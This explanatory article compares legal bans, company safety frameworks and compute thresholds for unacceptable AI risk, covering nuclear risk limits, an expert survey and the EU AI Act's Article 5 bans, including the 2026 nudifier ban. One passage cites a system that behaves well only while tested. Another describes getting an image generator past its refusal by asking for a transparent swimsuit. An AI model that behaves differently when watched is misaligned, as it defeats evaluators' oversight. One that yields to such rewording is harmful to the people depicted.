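# Who decides when AI risk is unacceptable: legal bans, company safety frameworks and automatic rules compared

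## What does it mean to call an AI risk unacceptable?

An unacceptable risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is one that a regulator or company refuses to take, or to let others take, whatever the benefit, unless someone first reduces it. In AI policy, the term covers risks as different as a government scoring its citizens by their behaviour and a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon.

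People have tried to define unacceptable AI risk in three ways. Legislators in the European Union banned a list of AI uses in Article 5 of the AI Act of 2024. The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities of a model would be dangerous and what the companies will do when a model has them. Other rules take effect automatically at a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computation above which a model falls under stricter EU rules.

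In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls risk unacceptable when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already happening or catastrophic risks are present. It advises organisations in these cases to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risk. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that NIST recommends setting "risk tolerances" but offers little guidance on how to define or use them.

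### Risk, tolerance and thresholds

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. They prefer it to the broader definition in general management standards, where risk means any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.

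Risk also differs from hazard. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm and a risk as the chance that the harm arises. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on the state of its valves, the wind and how close people live. An AI model's capabilities are closer to a hazard in this sense. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen poses little risk if nobody malicious can reach it, and much more if anyone can download it.

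A *risk tolerance* is the most risk a decision-maker is willing to accept, ideally stated as a likelihood and a severity. A *risk threshold* is a specific level of risk stated in the same terms, such as a yearly probability of a given number of deaths. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability, used as a proxy for risk because abilities are easier to test. But many standards treat tolerance and threshold as the same thing, and OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues would call capability thresholds.

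### Four places to draw the line

A ban on a *use* of AI forbids an activity, whichever model performs it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, for instance, bans some kinds of social scoring. Nobody has to estimate a probability to apply such a ban. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) connects the idea of intolerable risk with the treaties against chemical weapons and landmines, whose drafters treated some risks as inherently wrong and beyond managing. Legislators did not define "unacceptable risk" in EU law by likelihood and severity, so it is not a risk threshold.

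A *capability* limit applies to a model because of what it can do. For example, a company might decide not to sell a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon without extra safeguards, such as misuse filters or limits on access.

A limit on the *amount of risk* applies to the harm itself. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This rule limits marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists without it.

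The fourth option is a *proxy*, something easy to measure that tends to increase with danger. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Developers can forecast this number before training starts, but compute only roughly predicts a model's ability, which in turn only roughly predicts harm, so the errors accumulate. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

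A line drawn closer to actual harm is better justified, but it is harder to tell when a model has crossed it. Banning a particular use of AI partly avoids this trade-off, but it ignores how likely or severe the harm would be in a given case.

### How nuclear power and aviation do it

Other dangerous industries have had numerical risk limits for decades, and the British nuclear figures are among the best explained. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote them up after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor. The 1992 revision of HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) starts from risks that people already bear. The most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000, with only fishermen and small groups such as divers facing more. Members of the public had not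 agreed to take on the risk, so HSE wanted their limit to be at least ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For the lower threshold, HSE chose 1 in a million, roughly the yearly chance of being electrocuted at home, because risks at that level do not make people change their ordinary behaviour.

ONR still uses both numbers, which refer to one person's yearly risk of death from accidents at a nuclear site that expose people to radiation. Above 1 in 10,000 the risk is unacceptable, and below 1 in a million it is "broadly acceptable". (Koessler and colleagues give the figures per plant-year, but the regulator's table lists them as an individual's yearly risk from the whole site.) Between the two, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires adding safety measures until the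 cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Most nuclear activities fall in this middle band.

In HSE's usage, a risk is "tolerable" if people will live with it for the sake of a benefit while monitoring it and trying to reduce it, and "acceptable" if they will take it more or less as it stands.

Even with a published number for the upper line, an inspector still makes the decision. Apart from the legal limits on radiation doses, ONR's targets are guidance for its inspectors. When a plant exceeds one, ONR considers closing it, but may let it run if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan for the longer term. At some sites ONR has little choice, because a store of radioactive waste can't be switched off.

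Other regulators set limits on the probability or frequency of particular failures and accidents. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the US nuclear regulator wants the frequency of damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The limit for core damage is the same number as the British 1 in 10,000, but the British figure measures the risk of a person's death.

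Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must then show they meet it. At the time of their comparison, AI companies mostly did both themselves.

### Why equal expected deaths do not settle the matter

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected harm, and it seems natural to draw the line there. Take two imaginary risks:

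- a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing 1,000 people: 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year;
- a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of killing 1,000,000 people: 0.0000001 × 1,000,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year.

On this measure they are equally bad, but many regulators treat them differently, partly because deaths are only some of the damage. HSE pointed out that a very large nuclear accident would also leave land and buildings unusable and have long-term economic effects. It wanted society to judge such events by their "total detriment", though it had no way to calculate this.

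The probabilities of rare events are also hard to estimate. If 400 plants each carried the thousand-death risk, they would produce about one such accident in 25 years, which would give some indication of whether the estimate was right. Checking the million-death figure in the same way would take a thousand times as long. If the true probability of that accident were 1 in a million, the expected toll would be 1 death a year instead of 0.1, and no one could detect the mistake from accident records. HSE, for example, first estimated the yearly chance that plant failure would cause an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million. After allowing for factors it could not quantify, it would say only that the chance was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

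Regulators can express this caution as a curve, F(N) = C/N^a, where F(N) is the highest yearly frequency they allow for accidents that kill N or more people. C sets the overall strictness, and a sets how much extra weight large accidents get. With a = 1, the two imaginary risks count as equal. With a = 2, a curve that only just permits the thousand-death risk would limit million-death accidents to 1 in 10 billion a year, and the imaginary million-death risk is a thousand times more likely than that.

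A single cut-off can have the opposite effect. ONR has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more. It considers the risk unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 10 million. By that target alone, the thousand-death risk is ten times the limit, while the million-death risk is at the edge of the broadly acceptable range, because the target does not distinguish between a hundred deaths and a million. Anyone who applies a nuclear target to AI, where the worst imagined accidents are very large, should probably check which accidents it was meant to cover.

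One can argue for ignoring all this and counting every expected death the same. A regulator who spends more to prevent one death in a catastrophe than one death in a small accident could save more lives by shifting money to preventing small accidents. Koessler and colleagues list consistent spending across different dangers among the advantages of risk thresholds. But the argument depends on trustworthy probabilities, which are mostly missing for AI.

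Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by breaking it down into the failures of pumps, valves and operators that could lead to one. Jackson and colleagues argue that this works when people can list the ways a system might fail, but that nobody can yet do so for a general-purpose model, which can perform many kinds of task in settings its makers did not foresee. They find no consensus on the best available method. Many of the feared harms also involve deliberate misuse, for which nuclear regulation offers less of a precedent. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security decisions because it considers an "intelligent adversary" who plans an attack unsuited to numerical estimates.

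Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies use risk thresholds indirectly. A company would first state how much risk is too much. It would then map the ways a model could contribute to harm and work out at what level of ability the risk would pass that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases day-to-day decisions mainly on it. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of risk, and Koessler and colleagues have no complete remedy for that.

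### Who chooses the line, and who decides that a system has crossed it

These two questions separate the legal, voluntary and automatic approaches better than the content of the rules does.

| Approach | Who chooses the line? | Who or what decides that a system has crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rule | Legislators | Regulators and courts |
| Voluntary framework | The company | The company, sometimes with advice from outside testers |
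| Automatic rule | Legislators, regulators or a company | A measurement |

Real arrangements mix these approaches, and a nuclear power station uses all three. Parliament and regulators set legal dose limits. The operator estimates its own accident risk, which an inspector then judges. The control systems that HSE described shut the reactor down whenever anyone tries to run it outside its safe limits of pressure or temperature. Modern designs need no human action for the first half hour after a shutdown, so operators don't have to rush a decision. People choose the limits beforehand and take over again afterwards. The AI Act's compute threshold automates less. Crossing it changes a model's legal classification, but people still have to judge how dangerous the model is and what to do about it.

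The voluntary approach took its present shape at a summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

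Each company promised to publish a safety framework by a summit in France in early 2025, and to explain in it when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That promise is strong about what happens at a threshold but weak about where companies must set it. Under the text that Koessler and colleagues quote, companies could define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. They would take input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", but they would still choose the thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments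 and added that regulation would have to accompany them. At the same summit, 27 nations made a looser pledge to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Frameworks did follow. Three companies had published one when Koessler and colleagues wrote in mid-2024; *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve.

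### What experts want from thresholds

A few months after Seoul, researchers from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked specialists how such lines should work (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants. The results show little more than informed opinion at that time. All questions were optional, and the number of answers per statement fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end. The survey also never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have nudged people towards approving of them.

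Respondents firmly rejected letting companies alone choose the line (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments alone choose it (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). The two most popular statements were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

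The design respondents favoured closely resembles the British nuclear one. They wanted a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty in between to reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). They only mildly supported requiring numbers (0.62). But they were neutral (−0.02) about basing limits on the risks people accept in everyday life, which is close to how HSE arrived at its figures. They agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

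Respondents from private companies, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, tended to oppose using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17, against 0.79 among everyone else). They were also less supportive of a requirement to notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

Respondents were evenly split on the statement closest to an automatic rule, that a strict rule should bar deployment of any system that exceeds a risk threshold. The average response was 0.00, and the main reason was that risk estimates are unreliable. Respondents were much more willing to pause development and deployment once a model crosses a "red line", which the survey defined as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The average for that statement was 1.27.

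## How does the EU AI Act decide which uses to ban?

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. Those in the top tier, "unacceptable risk", are illegal under Article 5. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are legal if their makers and users meet a long list of requirements. The third tier carries transparency requirements. For example, chatbot makers must let people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, which is most AI, faces no new rules. The most capable general-purpose models are regulated separately from these tiers.

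Article 5 bans a list of specific practices instead of setting a general test for unacceptable risk. Legislators judged the risks when they wrote the list, and regulators and courts now decide whether a given product fits one of its descriptions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must assess each year whether the list needs changing and report its findings to lawmakers, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024).

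### The eight original bans

Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, covers:

1. **Manipulation:** AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
2. **Exploitation:** AI that does similar harm by exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.
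3. **Social scoring:** AI that rates people on their behaviour or characteristics, where the score leads to unfair treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life.
4. **Crime prediction:** AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits.
5. **Face scraping:** AI that builds or expands facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
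6. **Emotion inference:** AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. **Biometric categorisation:** AI that uses data about a person's body to infer their race, politics, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
8. **Live facial recognition:** police use of AI to identify people at a distance, in real time and in public places, with three exceptions.

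A ninth ban takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

Most of the bans cover selling or supplying a system in the EU as well as using it. An employer who uses a legal product in a banned way therefore breaks the law, even if the seller's contract prohibited that use. Research and testing before a product reaches the market are exempt, though trials in real-world conditions generally are not. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an independent online guide to the Act.

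Article 5 is only a few pages long, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the bans began, interprets it in 135 pages with dozens of examples. The Commission formally adopted guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also says that every case needs its own assessment, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats this in *Prohibited practices*.

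### When does influence become illegal manipulation?

Legislators limited the ban on manipulation to AI systems that meet conditions on the technique, its effect on behaviour and the resulting harm. A system must meet all three, with a plausible causal link from each to the next. A looser ban could cover a great many products, because nearly every advert and app tries to influence people.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Images that flash by too quickly to notice are subliminal, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam is deceptive. Nobody has to intend the technique, because, as the Commission points out, a system can learn manipulation from its training data or from people rewarding it with better ratings during training. The Commission gives the example of a system that recognises when someone is testing it and behaves well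 until the test is over. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong usually falls outside the ban, especially if the provider has warned users and added safeguards.

The technique must also distort behaviour, meaning that it appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission borrows a test from consumer law and asks how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets. If a system tailors its manipulation to one person, regulators can consider the effect on that person instead.

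Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the victim can be someone other than the person the system manipulated.

The ban does not apply if any condition is missing, as the Commission's examples show. Some companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as security training. These emails deceive people and distort their behaviour, but they do no significant harm, so they are legal. A language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and users freely agree, because the users have then made an informed choice. If someone becomes depressed while using an AI system because of events in their own life that the provider could not foresee, the system did not cause the harm.

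A wellbeing chatbot that urges people to exercise hard without resting or drinking water could meet every condition. If some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and the provider has taken no precautions, the chatbot is illegal even though the provider meant to make people healthier.

### What counts as social scoring?

The ban on social scoring applies to private companies as well as governments, but it does not cover most scoring. The Commission's examples include the scheme the term suggests, in which a government rates all its citizens.

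The ban on social scoring applies only if an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must lead to worse treatment for someone, or be capable of doing so. The treatment must also occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Adding a human reviewer does not avoid the ban if the AI's score still plays a sufficiently important part in the decision.

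The guidelines illustrate the test of context with two insurers that score customers and charge some of them more. A car insurer may raise a driver's premium if a device in the car shows that the driver speeds, as long as the increase is proportionate, because speeding is relevant to the risk it insures. A life insurer may not set premiums using spending data it got from a bank, because that data is unrelated to the risk it insures.

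A city council fails the test of proportion if it withdraws benefits from residents whom its software rates untrustworthy, partly because they returned library books late or did too little volunteering. Some cases fail both tests, such as the Commission's example of a tax authority that profiles parents by traits like low income and dual nationality to find child benefit fraud, then stops their payments and demands money back. The Commission compares this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

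Ordinary credit scoring remains legal if the lender uses relevant financial data and follows consumer protection law. Passengers' ratings of drivers, which only add up human opinions, also remain legal.

### When may police use live facial recognition?

A live system compares the faces of passers-by with a database while they are still there. The ban applies only to using such a system for law enforcement in places open to the public, so companies may still make and sell one under the rules for high-risk AI. Police may use it for three purposes:

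- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

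Even for one of these purposes, police can use the system only if the country's parliament has passed a law that allows it. Each member state can allow all three purposes, some of them or none, and in a country without such a law every use is illegal. The police force must then assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.

A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. It must find the search necessary and proportionate, and must limit the time, the area and the people the police may look for. In a case about access to data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor involved in the investigation was not independent enough to authorise that access. The Commission suggests that similar reasoning may apply to these searches.

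In an emergency, police may start using the system without permission if they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They may never make a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because the system reported a match. Normally, two trained people must each confirm the match before the police act on it. After each use, the police must notify the national data protection and market surveillance authorities.

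These rules can prohibit even a fairly careful search. In one of the Commission's examples, witnesses describe a man they saw before several burglaries. The police run live facial recognition for one weekend, in one neighbourhood, against a small set of photographs that match the description. This is illegal because burglary is not on the list of serious crimes. If a kidnapper were driving a child across the same neighbourhood, police could use the system to find the child, provided national law allowed it and they had authorisation.

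### Borderline cases in the Commission's guidelines

Many of the Commission's examples come in pairs that differ in one detail. A shopping centre that uses live facial recognition for itself to catch shoplifters is outside the ban, because it is not doing law enforcement. If the police ask the centre to do it for them, using the same cameras and software becomes illegal. The centre's own use might still break other laws, and the Commission notes that data protection authorities in France and Spain have opposed facial recognition at football grounds.

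In another case, someone organises a street protest without notifying the city, an offence that carries at most six months in prison. Police could not run a live search for this offence, but Article 5 does not stop them from later comparing faces in street-camera recordings with photographs on social media, because it covers only real-time identification. The Commission treats this as high-risk use and doubts that the search would be "strictly necessary", as data protection law requires. It based the example on a Russian case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the use of facial recognition on a protester. It is also unclear how long police must wait before a search is no longer "real-time". The Commission's rule of thumb is that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place.

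Under the Act, a university may also use software that follows students' eye movements during online exams to catch them reading forbidden notes, but not software that infers from their eyes that they are anxious.

### Working through one product

Suppose a company sells software in the EU that infers from call-centre workers' voices when they are angry and reports this to their managers. The ban on emotion inference applies when someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU, the system infers emotions from biometric data, this happens at work or in education, and there is no medical or safety reason for it. Biometric data means data about a person's body or the way they move, speak or type. The product meets all four conditions, so it is illegal, and the Commission gives almost exactly this example. The table below changes one fact at a time.

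| Change | Is it still illegal under this ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The employer wants to detect burnout | Yes | The medical exception does not cover general monitoring of wellbeing |
| The software listens to job applicants | Yes | The workplace includes recruitment |
| The seller's contract forbids use on staff | Yes, for the employer | Users have to obey the ban whatever the contract says |
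| The software reports an "angry attitude" | Yes | A different label does not change what it infers |
| Workers use it only for their own training | No | This is legal if the results never reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job |
| The software listens to customers | No | Customers are neither workers nor students |
| The software detects tiredness | No | Tiredness is a physical state, not an emotion |
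| The software reads transcripts of the calls | Probably not | Written words are not biometric data |

The customer version would still be a high-risk system, subject to its own duties. It could also fall under the ban on manipulation. If the software secretly detected when a customer was in the mood to buy and raised the price at that moment, the Commission would consider this manipulation, and it would be illegal if the harm were significant.

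Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions at work, without mentioning biometric data. The Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system". On this reading, a manager may not use software to judge workers' feelings from their tone of voice on calls, but probably may use it to judge them from transcripts of the same calls. Biometric data also includes the way someone types, but not the text they type. The Court of Justice could decide that the ban is wider.

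### Are the bans too narrow?

The legal study *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the scope of Article 5's bans as limited, and they do have gaps. Legislators explained the ban on emotion inference by citing serious doubts about whether AI can read emotions reliably, since people express them differently across cultures and situations. Those doubts apply just as much in a shop, where the practice is legal. The ban on scraping covers faces but not voices. It also excludes databases that companies finished before February 2025, although data protection law still applies to them. None of the bans address AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

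The Act gives the state larger exceptions. It does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor runs them. An intelligence agency can therefore use live facial recognition without any of the authorisations that the police need. Police may also install cameras capable of facial recognition outside places of worship, doctors' offices or bars popular with gay people. The Commission considers only certain uses of those cameras illegal.

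Legislators also left important terms undefined, above all "significant harm". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how the harm combines with others. These factors can conflict. If a shopping assistant tricked a million people into wasting €20 each, the total loss of €20 million would look significant, and the Commission says the number of people matters. But it also says the effect on each individual must be "material and significant", and €20 is a small loss for most people. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether this product is legal.

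Defenders of narrow bans reply that broad ones would be unlawful or unworkable. EU legislation may not go further than its aims require, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on people's rights only where these are necessary and proportionate. A company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover also needs to know in advance what is forbidden. The Commission says it interprets the bans proportionately, to protect people while promoting innovation and legal certainty. A ban on all subliminal techniques would also stop a chatbot from using them to help people quit smoking, a use the Commission considers harmless. Practices that Article 5 does not ban often still fall under the high-risk rules, data protection law or consumer law.

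This is a good reason to require harm before banning a technique, but a weaker reason to leave the harm undefined. The words "significant harm" narrow the ban but also make its limits less clear, which makes it harder to enforce. A year after the bans began, no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

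The argument does not fully explain the police exceptions either. Legislators treated live searches more strictly partly because police act on the results immediately, with little chance to check or correct them. But legislators also worried that people would feel watched and stay away from demonstrations, and people with that fear have much the same reason to stay away if police can search the recordings the next day.

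### Do the tiers measure risk or express political choices?

Legal scholars can read the four tiers in two ways. One reading compares them with the bands that British nuclear regulators use. Practices in the top tier are intolerable, makers of high-risk systems must reduce the risk as far as feasible, and the remaining risks are broadly acceptable. On this view, the bans are precautions against severe harms that nobody can yet estimate well. The wording on manipulation partly supports this reading, because "reasonably likely" and "significant harm" are rough versions of likelihood and severity.

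The other reading is that legislators decided which practices a democracy should not allow and then called them risks. Much of what the bans protect, such as dignity, privacy and equality, has no agreed unit of measurement, and the Act sets no numerical limits for it. The Commission says the prohibited practices violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". On that view, they would violate those rights however rarely they caused injury.

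The political reading seems to fit most of the list better. Only the bans on manipulation and exploitation require that significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely. The ban on face scraping applies even if the resulting database never misidentifies anyone. Live facial recognition is a mixed case. Before authorising a search, a court or other authority must consider the seriousness, likelihood and scale of both the harm that would occur without it and its effects on people's rights. But member states decide whether to allow the exceptions at all, so the same search for a murder suspect, with the same chance of error, can be legal in one country and illegal in another.

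The reasons for each ban affect what evidence could change the list. Legislators banned emotion-reading software at work and in education partly because they doubted its accuracy, and perfect software would remove that doubt. But they also banned it because employers and schools have so much power over the people they would monitor, and greater accuracy might make that problem worse.

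## Have the EU's bans changed what companies sell?

There is little public evidence that the EU's bans have changed what companies sell. As of early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine under Article 5 of the AI Act. The newest ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, is the easiest to check because websites openly offer the service it forbids. Researchers visited these websites on the day the ban took effect.

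### How the ban on AI-made sexual images came about

A nudifier is software that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The original bans in Article 5 did not mention nudifiers. Legislators acted after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. In early 2026, X users used Grok to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). In January, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

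Politicians are among the targets of sexual deepfakes. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They linked 50 members to such deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six women MEPs, but the evidence for some of them is weak. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that placed a link to a nudifier beside their biography or portrait, and some of the remaining search results may never have led to an image.

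Shultz and colleagues argue that existing EU law acts only after the harm has occurred and relies on victims to find and report the images. Its strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites that are often offshore. A ban on the tools themselves is supposed to act before the harm occurs.

The Commission had already proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to simplify and delay rules that companies and governments were not ready for. Supporters of the ban added it to the proposed amendments. Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, backed this "Grok amendment" in talks between governments. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara led the effort in Parliament, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Governments' comments to the Council of the EU (2026) included a warning against duplicating EU laws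 that already covered such content.

The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, applies the new ban from 2 December 2026. It also postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, the requirements do not apply to products that fall just outside a ban, such as software that infers customers' emotions.

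### What the new ban covers

Point (ba) of Article 5 prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Point (bb) prohibits the same for child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The only exception to point (bb) is for people whom national law allows to make such material, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking that a system will not generate it.

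Consent under point (ba) must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular image or change. Someone who once posed nude has therefore not agreed to an AI-made sex video. A company whose product exists to make intimate images should give the person depicted a reliable way to consent, and be able to prove that the person did so.

The preamble to the law further narrows point (ba) by excluding cartoonish bodies, invented people and apps for trying on clothes, provided no intimate parts are visible. Brightening an existing nude photograph is legal, but making it more revealing without consent is not. The ban still covers a credible likeness of a person in an absurd setting, such as on the Moon.

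Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making forbidden material. An advertising agency may keep using a badly protected image generator for lawful work, and it does not break the ban if the system produces a nude by accident. It does if it deliberately bypasses the filters to undress someone in an image. The AI Act exempts purely personal use, so a private individual who uses AI to undress an acquaintance in a photograph would probably face criminal law instead.

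For suppliers, a dedicated nudifier is illegal because of its purpose. A general image generator, which can also draw landscapes and logos, is illegal only if both of these are true:

- users can foreseeably and repeatedly get forbidden material from it without significant technical modification;
- it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that the supplier observes or hears about.

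Suppliers may still develop models that can make such images. The European Parliament and Council suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive users. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

Suppose an image generator refuses to undress a woman in a photograph but complies when the user asks it to put her in a transparent swimsuit. Anyone could repeat that trick, so the supplier should have foreseen it and must fix it once someone reports it. If a user downloads the model and retrains it on pornography, that looks like a significant technical modification, so the original supplier is probably not liable.

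This part of the ban resembles a company safety framework more than it does the rest of Article 5. Whether the product is legal depends on what it can do and how well its safeguards work, but unlike under a company framework, a regulator can overrule the company. The law sets no failure rate that counts as "sufficiently" low. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft when it took effect and are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

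### Who can enforce Article 5?

Fines for prohibited practices became possible on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their enforcement authorities. However, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, 18 months after the original bans began to apply.

Many governments were late in setting up enforcement. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only that summer. In late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the new ban. Belgium will probably appoint its telecoms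 regulator, but its parliament has yet to approve the necessary law. Austria still had not named an authority on the day the ban began, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026).

National authorities handle most AI systems. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. A third body supervises the EU's own institutions, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office would probably be responsible for Grok on X on both grounds.

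When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a product, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, so cases can be slow to start. A request sent on 2 August 2026 could have waited until 2 December for an answer.

No authority has publicly announced a formal investigation under Article 5 either. On the day the nudifier ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. It used the DSA, which regulates the platforms that distribute nudifiers, rather than the AI Act, which regulates the companies that make them.

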